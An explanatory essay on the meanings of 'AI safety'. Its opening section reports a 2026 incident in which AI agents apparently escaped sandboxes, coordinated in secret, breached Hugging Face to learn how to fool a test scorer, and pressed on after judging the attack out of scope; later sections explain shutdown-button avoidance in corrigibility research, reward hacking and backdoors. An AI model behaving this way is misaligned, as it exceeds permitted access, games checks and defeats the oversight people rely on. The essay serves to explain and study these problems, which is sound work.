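# What "AI safety" means: technical research, governance work and the dispute over the term

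## Technical and non-technical work: one incident, many jobs

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm through accident, misuse or the loss of human control. In the technical part of this work, researchers and engineers change, test or explain AI systems. The non-technical part concerns the people and institutions that build, use and regulate those systems, and includes strategy, policy, law, company governance, campaigning, training and funding. Some people use "AI safety" only for the technical research, while others use it for work on every harm that AI can cause.

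Both kinds of work followed from a single event in the summer of 2026, which makes it a convenient place to learn the vocabulary.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, each carrying out a long task by itself with software tools. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no open connection to the internet. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards on its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round the isolation, exchanged messages over unauthorised channels, and broke into outside systems. Their main target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

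According to OpenAI, an agent first left a message for others on 12 May, during a training run. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared board for such messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not understand what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

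Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from end to end. The intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

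The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In its July announcement, OpenAI said the motive was to steal the answers. METR, whose investigators had some 1,300 transcripts, concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR's account has better evidence behind it, and OpenAI had called its own first findings preliminary. The attack gained the agents nothing, because the scorer did not contain the check they were trying to get past.

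In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed another case, in which an OpenAI agent had gained access in June to files on a government health-statistics portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September.

### Who had work to do afterwards

Containment was the urgent job. OpenAI's engineers built more isolated sandboxes, cut more of the research systems off from the internet, and extended their automatic monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That figure calls for some caution because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title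 as METR's report, also lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the questions the outside investigators had no remit to examine.

Other engineers worked on the models themselves. When a task is broken or impossible, a model ought to report that and stop. OpenAI now rewards this in training and uses exercises in which a model has to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them. This work is AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals or values its developers or users intend. In the transcripts, one agent showed a lack of alignment when it noted in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" but kept the goal anyway. Other agents looked at the message board, called the activity unethical and left.

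Definitions of alignment vary. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes it as the science of making AI systems reflect human values and keep to safety rules. Another definition is making them do what their users intend. A model that robs a bank competently at a criminal's request meets the second definition but violates most people's values. In July the agents failed by both definitions, so the difference did not matter. Some writers also use "alignment" as a name for the whole field, which causes a lot of confusion.

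Containment, monitoring and alignment training are all technical safety work, which is research and engineering that changes, tests or explains AI systems so that they do less harm. A well-contained model may still be badly aligned, so OpenAI needed engineers working on both containment and alignment.

Evaluators were involved both before and after the incident. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and ExploitGym was one. After the incident, OpenAI let in three outsiders to study what had happened: two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does safety research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, on terms that OpenAI largely set. There was too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. But METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told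 The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' own reasoning.

Managers had to decide whether to carry on. OpenAI paused some training and began to write clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People can see why such a rule helps without understanding neural networks. Such rules are part of AI governance, which covers the norms, institutions, laws and company rules that shape how AI is built and used, and the study of them. The handling of the warning in late May was a governance failure, because somebody at OpenAI had seen the behaviour but the people in charge of the response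 in July did not know what it implied.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order a company to shut down a dangerous model, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. Campaign groups including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. AI policy, one part of governance, concerns what governments and companies should decide. The incident also raised questions for lawyers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* expected disputes over liability and disclosure standards.

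Analysts asked what the incident implied. Within a week, Bailey (2026) had drawn governance questions from it in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*. Some of these questions apply well beyond OpenAI. The company expects other developers' models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach comparable ability soon. If that is right, how much do rules that bind a few large American firms help? This question belongs to AI strategy, which is research on how AI may develop and which actions would improve the outcome.

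These terms overlap. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects competing definitions of each. One defines AI strategy as "the study of big picture AI policy questions", which makes strategy a branch of policy. Another defines AI governance as the study of how norms, policies and institutions can help humanity through the transition to advanced AI, which is close to what other writers call strategy. When one of these terms appears in a job title, the duties listed under it are a better guide to the work.

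"AI risk" is an even looser term. It means the dangers themselves, but people often use it as shorthand for the danger of catastrophe, and sometimes for all the work done on such dangers. The most extreme danger is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's prospects. The July incident did modest damage by any of these measures, but OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The evidence supports that description in one respect, because agents can now get round technical controls and work together without any human telling them to. People could still stop the agents in July, when Hugging Face shut out the intruders and OpenAI ended the runs, but it is unclear whether they could stop much more capable ones.

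### Where the technical line falls

Soon after the announcement, experts disagreed about where the fault lay. KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected to talk of an AI going rogue: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University emphasized the model's autonomy and thought the attack was almost entirely self-directed.

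Later evidence partly supports each of them and shows faults in both the system and the organisation around it. When OpenAI retested its models with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100, so the human decision mattered a great deal. But Cools also maintained that the system had followed specific instructions, which fits badly with transcripts in which agents remarked that they had strayed from their task and carried on.

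That suggests one way to separate technical from non-technical work, by whether it acts on the AI system or on the people and institutions around it. Two other tests are common. One is based on method and counts work as technical if it needs machine learning, the techniques by which computers learn from data. The other is based on the worker's training, so whatever a machine-learning specialist does counts as technical. The three tests often classify the same work differently.

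| Example | By method | By object | By the worker's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study | Technical | Technical | Technical |
| Compute threshold in a law | Partly technical | Non-technical | Mostly non-technical |
| Dangerous-capability test | Technical | Technical | Mixed |
| Open letter | Non-technical | Non-technical | Depends on the author |

An interpretability study looks inside a neural network to explain why it produces the outputs it does. Everybody files it in the same place.

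A compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a legal duty begins, is harder to classify as technical or non-technical work. The shutdown bill contains a version of one, since it would apply to systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing. Lawyers can draft such a clause, and it applies to companies, but choosing the number and keeping it up to date requires technical knowledge. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Hardware improved so quickly that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts. A limit in dollars would also become outdated, because a system of the same ability becomes cheaper to build each year and eventually falls below the limit.

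The last column is hard to fill in for a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a model can do something harmful such as break into computers, because the expertise needed depends on the harm. ExploitGym required people who understand software security, and a test for help with biological weapons requires biologists. The object test is also slightly less clear here, because the evaluator works on a model but produces evidence for a manager or regulator to use in a decision. This overlap is usually called technical AI governance, meaning technical work that produces tools for governing AI, such as tests, audit methods or ways to verify how chips are used.

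Sorting work by the training of the person who did it fails for the open letter. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public message accusing it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Understanding AI reported that Coxon had spent three years training models at the two companies. Judged by Coxon's background, the message was technical work, but it contained no research and criticized the conduct of two firms. A lawyer could have made the same accusation in the same words. Coxon's background helps explain why people listened, and training matters to anyone hiring or choosing a career, but it is the weakest of the three tests for classifying the work itself. The object test is the best, provided one accepts that some evaluations will be borderline.

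Which of these jobs count as "AI safety" depends on how the term is defined. In a statement that OpenAI published with its July announcement, Delangue wrote that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", and his remedy was broad access to AI for people who defend computer systems. Many researchers would call that cybersecurity. The term has four meanings in current use. The technical definition covers a field of technical research, which includes the engineers and evaluators but not the lawmakers. The catastrophic-risk definition covers all work, technical or not, that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. The all-harms definition covers all work to prevent or reduce any harm from AI, from biased hiring software to human extinction. Under the security definition, AI safety is the state's task of guarding against demonstrable national-security dangers such as cyberattacks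 and weapons, though supporters of this definition often prefer to drop the word "safety".

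## How the terms arose, from "Friendly AI" to "AI governance"

"AI safety" has four meanings today largely because the people who first worried about superhuman AI renamed their subject several times, and engineers, companies and governments then used the new names for other purposes. The earliest name was "Friendly AI".

### Friendly AI and safety engineering

In September 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), set aside a long paper on building a superhuman AI to write what he planned as a short one on making such an AI benevolent. It took eight months, and the first draft was more than twice as long as the rest of the original paper. Yudkowsky announced the draft to a mailing list on 18 April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). In May the website KurzweilAI published a brief introduction, *What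 is Friendly AI?* (2001), and Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) followed on 15 June.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. Because such systems might quickly improve far past the human level, he rejected any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. That left the design of the AI's goals as the way to make it safe.

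Governments had a small and mostly unwelcome part in this plan. Yudkowsky gave policy about a dozen of the book's more than 270 pages. The table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. The institute later argued that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because AI promised large benefits and a competitive advantage to whoever had it. It thought promoting well-designed AI was the better course. The earliest work on the subject was therefore technical partly because its founders expected little from politics.

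Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, came to the word "safety" by arguing against machine ethics, a field whose researchers wanted to build machines that could make moral decisions. His paper *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, from a 2011 conference and published in 2013, called this misguided. It proposed instead a science of safety engineering, which would try to build systems that could prove they were safe even while they repeatedly improved themselves. In an interview with MIRI, he said that machine ethicists were trying to build "an artificial ethicist", whereas people needed machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding".

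The two vocabularies soon mixed. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox made much the same proposal but asked for systems with "human-friendly values". Joshua Fox worked with the Singularity Institute.

### From "control" to "alignment"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made "the control problem" the standard phrase for a while with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The problem is how the builders of a superintelligent system can ensure it does what they intend, either by limiting what it can do or by shaping its goals. Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares disliked the word "control" because, to them, it suggested making an AI with bad goals and then forcing it to do good things.

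The phrase that replaced it owes a good deal to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook. In *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay of 14 November, Russell (2014) wrote of "the value alignment problem". The Future of Humanity Institute reproduced the central argument. Designers give an AI a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the AI looks for the highest score. If the score depends on only *k* of the world's *n* variables, the AI will often push the others to extreme values, because the score doesn't penalize this, and one of them may be something people care about. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

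Russell also saw the problem in machines short of superintelligence. In another essay, for Edge, he mentioned a possible threat to the species but gave home robots and self-driving cars as a "much more immediate reason" to study value alignment. The expression also had a forgotten earlier use that did not concern catastrophe. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) treated the relation between a user and a machine as an instance of the principal-agent problem, the economic question of how to delegate work to someone whose interests differ from yours.

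Who first called the whole field "alignment" is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the term "AI alignment problem" was introduced in "Corrigibility", a 2014 paper they wrote with Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. The claim appears in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A corrigible AI cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and the paper explains why this is hard to arrange. Suppose an AI scores outcomes by a function U1, and a button switches it to another function, U2, under which it shuts down. An AI that plans ahead will keep people away from the button, because a shutdown scores badly under U1. One repair is a combined function that equals U1 if nobody presses the button and U2 if somebody does, but the AI then gains by steering people towards whichever function promises the higher score.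 It may even frighten them into pressing the button. Scaling the functions to make the expected scores equal helps only until those expectations change. Soares and colleagues tried several such designs and left the problem open.

The dates suggest that "Corrigibility" was not the source of the name "alignment". On 18 October 2014, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced it as a contribution to "Friendly AI research". Rob Bensinger of MIRI later checked drafts of the institute's research agenda and found "Friendly AI" on 23 October but "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's essay appeared between those dates. Soares and colleagues may also have revised their paper before presenting it in January 2015. However, MIRI had already used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", and Russell, when asked at a public event, denied having coined the name. On this evidence,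 Russell's wording was probably the immediate prompt, and MIRI turned it into the name of a field.

The research agenda was originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* and survives in a later version as Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The word "alignment" then spread slowly. According to a timeline in the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Paul Christiano, an influential researcher, used it in 2016 while still preferring "AI control" for some purposes. The Alignment Newsletter and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, both date from 2018.

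The meaning of "AI alignment" was never settled. By January 2017 Yudkowsky was using it for the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that it produces good outcomes. Christiano objected that this would include AI ethics and even work on making AI more capable, if such work improved the outcome. He eventually adopted "intent alignment" for the narrower problem of getting an AI to try to do what people want. Researchers outside this circle often meant something even narrower. Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017) recounts that AI researchers, when pressed about whose values they meant, typically answered "the user's values", while Russell had written of the values of the human race.

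### What changed in 2015 and 2016

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit less than a year old, gathered AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence at a conference in Puerto Rico. It then published an open letter, signed by prominent researchers and Elon Musk, that called for research on "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" as well as on making it more capable. The accompanying paper, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), covered law and economics as well as the possibility of superintelligent machines, so researchers could sign the letter without predicting that AI would cause a catastrophe.

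"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, wrote about accidents in machine-learning systems, mostly using a cleaning robot as their example. They set out five research problems that ordinary engineers could start on. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* calls the paper a landmark and records that Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Partnership on AI both launched that year.

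David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, says that people whose real concern was extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to gain legitimacy, broadening the subject to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger cites "Concrete Problems" as an example. The effort partly succeeded, but the term then became too vague for the people who had promoted it. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, accepted being called an AI safety researcher but not an AI *existential* safety researcher.

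"Existential safety" was the answer to this dilution. Krueger had a hand in it, as co-author with Andrew Critch of a 2020 research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. The term has since acquired its own history: Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, define AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction or worse. Bensinger, whom *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes, accepted "AGI existential safety" as a name for the whole aim and kept "alignment" for its technical side. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.)

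One problem with Krueger's history is that the word "safety" was in use before 2015. Yampolskiy was using it by 2011, Fox wrote about safety engineering while at the Singularity Institute, and in 2013 MIRI's interviewer treated "AI safety" as an ordinary name for the subject. People who feared extinction therefore did not need to borrow the word from the makers of self-driving cars.

Krueger's claim about what the word covered is better supported. A common theme of the early safety research that Yampolskiy reviewed was confining a superintelligent machine to secure hardware. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price reported that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, sometimes felt more likely to die from "an AI accident" than from cancer or heart disease. Four years later Amodei and colleagues were using "accident" for lesser mishaps, such as those a cleaning robot might cause. Yampolskiy's own usage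 widened too. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) compiled failures of existing AI systems and judged that safety failures in narrow AI, which does one kind of task, were about as serious as failures in cybersecurity.

The claim about motive is the weakest part. It rests mainly on an insider's memory, and the 2015 letter should be the best example, but its title used "robust and beneficial" where Krueger's account would suggest "safety". Russell's interest in home robots also looks sincere. Somebody who thinks a badly specified goal causes small accidents now and enormous ones later has good reason to study both, whether or not doing so also makes the research respectable.

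### Strategy, policy and governance

Names for the non-technical work came later. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, began a series of posts called "AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis". "AI strategy" became a common label for questions that designing a friendly machine could not answer, such as who was likely to build advanced AI first and whether a race between developers would make it more dangerous.

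Bostrom's group at Oxford began to use the language of government. In 2016 Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn wrote a paper on "policy desiderata" for the development of superintelligence, and Bostrom followed it with a talk about how the control problem interacts with "the governance problem". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Pavaloiu and Kose, 2017), a survey written in France and Turkey, lists both in its bibliography, so the new vocabulary was already spreading beyond Oxford. It credits Yampolskiy with "AI safety engineering" and treats AI safety as the technical, applied side of AI ethics. Many people in AI safety and in AI ethics would now reject that classification.

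Dafoe, a political scientist, introduced the lasting name in "AI Governance: A Research Agenda", which the Future of Humanity Institute published in 2018. It divides the subject into three parts. The technical landscape covers what AI can do and how fast that is changing. AI politics covers how governments, companies and publics will compete or cooperate over AI. Ideal governance covers what arrangements people would choose if they could cooperate. Yudkowsky had thought regulation would probably be a nuisance, but Dafoe treated institutions as a research problem that would remain even if engineers solved the technical one, because somebody would still have to decide who builds the systems and for whose benefit.

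Research centres helped establish the term. Dafoe led a programme on the governance of AI at Oxford, which later became an independent centre, and Georgetown University opened its Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington in 2019. Political scientists and lawyers could work on AI risk without calling themselves safety researchers, which is one reason it remains unclear whether "AI safety" includes them.

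### A product technique and a term of government

In 2020 "alignment" was still a specialist term, though its use was spreading. That year, the fourth edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, featured the alignment problem prominently in its introductory material. Language models soon made alignment a practical problem for companies.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, only predicted the next piece of text. It could translate but had no tendency to follow instructions, so users had to set up text for it to complete. In an example from Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a user who wants the French for "apple" types a short list of fruits with their translations and leaves the last translation blank for the model to fill in "Pomme". OpenAI's engineers taught the model to follow instructions by having people write example answers and rank the model's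 attempts, then training it to produce what people preferred. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

ChatGPT came from the same technique. Alignment had become the step that turns a text predictor into something a company can sell, and, as Krueger describes it, problems that researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to AI almost overnight. The word "alignment" had meant getting a model to *want* to do what people want, but researchers began to use it for just getting the model to do it. A model can behave well in tests without having the intended goals. Krueger also argues that alignment would not be enough to prevent disaster. In the 2010s "safety" had been the respectable word, but Krueger recently heard from a researcher who did "just" alignment and "not that crazy safety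 stuff".

Governments still chose the term "AI safety". Nerlich (2024), in *AI safety*, traced the phrase in a database of English-language news and found that its use rose sharply soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute the same month, and the United States launched one in February 2024, though both have since changed their names. By the time of the US launch, Nerlich reports, some people feared that the definition was stretching to cover everything from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

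In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how a phrase from such a small community spread so far. They studied web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and found overlapping groups that had merged into one community. Its founding ideas came from the study of existential risk; from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; and from longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. The same networks recruited people, funded and discussed their work, and sent them into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they kept using the community's terms.

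The LessWrong timeline, an insider's account, supports this by tracing nearly every current use of "AI alignment" at least partly to MIRI, including the uses at OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley. The study does less to explain why the terms caught on when they did, since the forums and prizes existed before ChatGPT and most of the news coverage came after it. The origin of an idea also doesn't determine whether it is true. GPT-3's failure to follow instructions was a problem for OpenAI regardless of which community had predicted it.

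## AI safety as a technical research field

In the technical sense, AI safety is research that finds and fixes the faults that lead AI systems to do harm their makers did not intend. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines it as "an area of machine learning research that aims to identify causes of unintended behavior" and to develop tools that make these systems work safely and reliably. CSET contrasts machine learning systems with aircraft control systems, which engineers can validate and show to be extremely unlikely to fail. Engineers have no similar guarantee for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

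CSET sorts the research into robustness, assurance and specification. A robust system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means that human operators can analyse and understand the system, and specification means making its behaviour match what the designer intended. The definition excludes operator training, although CSET considers it worth substantial attention.

### The five problems

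Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set much of the field's early agenda. Their subject was accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. A designer can give a system the wrong objective. The objective may also be right but too expensive to check often, or the system may do damage while it learns or draw the wrong lesson from limited data. The paper's cleaning robot illustrates all five problems:

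- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask people about every object it finds.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should experiment with ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
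- **Distributional shift:** habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Reward hacking has since caused real trouble, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once, such as how to prevent unwanted side effects. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A more general penalty would grow with *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the office's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. The robot would then resist every change, including changes made by people. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had stood still. That fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing may be dangerous.

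Each of these proposals is precise enough for others to find its flaws. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussions of superintelligence often lacked this precision, and that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively.

### How the field divides its work

Later agendas were broader. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defined ML safety as machine-learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme ones. It divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which uses machine learning to protect the surroundings in which AI systems run, for example by patching insecure software or helping officials forecast events.

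The nearest thing to an agreed map is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It covers technical research on general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes AI policy research. The map has three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how severe and how likely a harm is.
- **Development** follows the usual steps of safety engineering: specify what the system should do, build it, and verify that it does it.
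- **Control** means monitoring a system after its creation and intervening when it misbehaves.

The boundaries between research areas such as development and control depend on what one counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons belongs to development if it is considered part of the system, and to control if it is considered a check on the system.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new edition is still "not a policy document", but its priorities now include shared reporting of serious incidents and the screening of commercial DNA orders. Neither of these changes an AI system, so the technical definition is getting harder to apply, even for people who endorse it.

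### Reasons for a technical boundary

The best reason to keep the field technical is that it lets people check one another's results. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complained that AI safety was "poorly defined and inconsistently measured" and tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything distinct from general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ability tests and found the single direction along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. Each model's position along that direction was its capabilities score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed their ranking by capability.

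For many benchmarks the two rankings were close. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of conversation that researchers used as a measure of alignment, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the two main American college admission tests correlate at 81.5%. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher "alignment" score and advertise it as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. As a remedy, they defined AI safety, within machine learning, as research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements".

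That definition is a little too strict. A property can matter for safety and also improve with general ability, and a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything useful, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. But their study could embarrass the field only because researchers had produced numbers to check, which an essay about the future of humanity doesn't provide.

It is unclear how far the field shares its methods. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), "safety" means resistance to hostile inputs in computer vision, safe movement in robotics and reliable inference in healthcare. Researchers also disagree about whether safety includes defence against attackers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" only for unintended harm in settings without an adversary, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count defence against adversaries as part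 of robustness.

A second argument is that engineers and officials already understand safety engineering. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Branding* that politicians and military leaders nod and smile at the word "safety", while people hearing "AI alignment" for the first time don't know what it means. Both this claim and one reply to it are anecdotal; the reply cited a friend who had visited Washington and said military leaders dislike "safety". Byrnes also wanted "AGI safety" to include strategy and forecasting, so his argument supports using the word "safety" more than it supports limiting the field to technical research.

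The last argument is that safety research and policy research require different expertise. ETO, which tracks research fields, worked with CSET's analysts on a definition for labeling articles as AI safety research or not. Public policy research is less likely to qualify because it generally aims to change other people's incentives, whereas safety research deals directly with how to build and deploy a safer system. ETO does include some governance measures, if they affect how a system performs. Knowing how to make a model resist hostile inputs is little help in judging whether a licensing law would work or who would evade it.

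Hendrycks and colleagues argue that technical research can help regulators, who can set higher and less intrusive standards when researchers have solutions ready.

Some people add that presenting political proposals as science reduces trust. A law on AI depends on how much risk people will accept and who should bear it, and experiments on neural networks can't settle either question. If researchers call their preferred law a scientific result, its opponents have a reason to doubt the researchers' other results too. This is plausible but hard to prove. The Singapore documents offer some indirect support, since staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and Alibaba all contributed to the 2026 edition even though they seem unlikely to agree on export controls.

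### A branch of safety engineering

Some researchers go further and treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this view in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) but explain what it would require. Research would belong to AI safety if it applied the methods of safety engineering, which are to identify hazards, analyse how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. Aiming to prevent harm would not be enough, because plenty of other work shares that aim. Much existing research would qualify. For example, studying how a badly specified reward makes a system misbehave identifies a hazard, and testing a model on hostile inputs measures the reliability of a component.

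These methods don't transfer easily to AI, however. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) says that engineers measure risk by connecting what people value to something observable, then using probability to deal with uncertainty. It is unclear how far AI safety benchmarks do either. Safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, come from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that the traditional form is insufficient for AI, partly because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompts, its tools and how people use it. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected this in 2021, because methods for making electromechanical hardware safe had not carried over to software and they saw no reason why software methods should carry over to machine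 learning.

Safety engineering is also less purely technical than its admirers in AI sometimes assume, so anyone who takes it as the model for AI safety will have to study management as well. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of earlier technological disasters, draws on systems safety, which treats safety as a property of the machines and the people around them together. By that standard, many AI developers confuse making a product work better with making it safe. The 2025 Singapore document reflects part of this view by including, under "system safety assessment", whether a company has a process for passing a worrying discovery up to its senior leaders. OpenAI's handling of the warning in May 2026 shows why such a process matters.

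### Where alignment fits

Alignment is one part of this technical field. In 2018, Paul Christiano gave the best-known narrow definition, which is that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill, so an aligned AI can still make mistakes. In Christiano's example, an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges.

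Such mistakes can be serious. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe an AI agent running a power grid that doesn't know a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a blackout. The agent may have been trying to do exactly what its operator wanted. In that case, better motives would not have prevented the blackout, but better information or a separate check on each action before it took effect might have.

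Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this a "mistake" and reserve "misalignment" for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. They set mistakes aside because ordinary practices such as testing already make severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and they expect similar practices to work on AI. That is reasonable for the very large harms they study, but less reassuring for smaller ones, such as a hospital losing power.

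A lot of technical safety work is therefore not alignment in Christiano's sense:

- **Robustness** research includes teaching a driving system to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and to ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
- **Monitoring** includes the search for backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker plants during training. A face-recognition system might work perfectly until somebody wearing a particular piece of jewellery walks up to the door.
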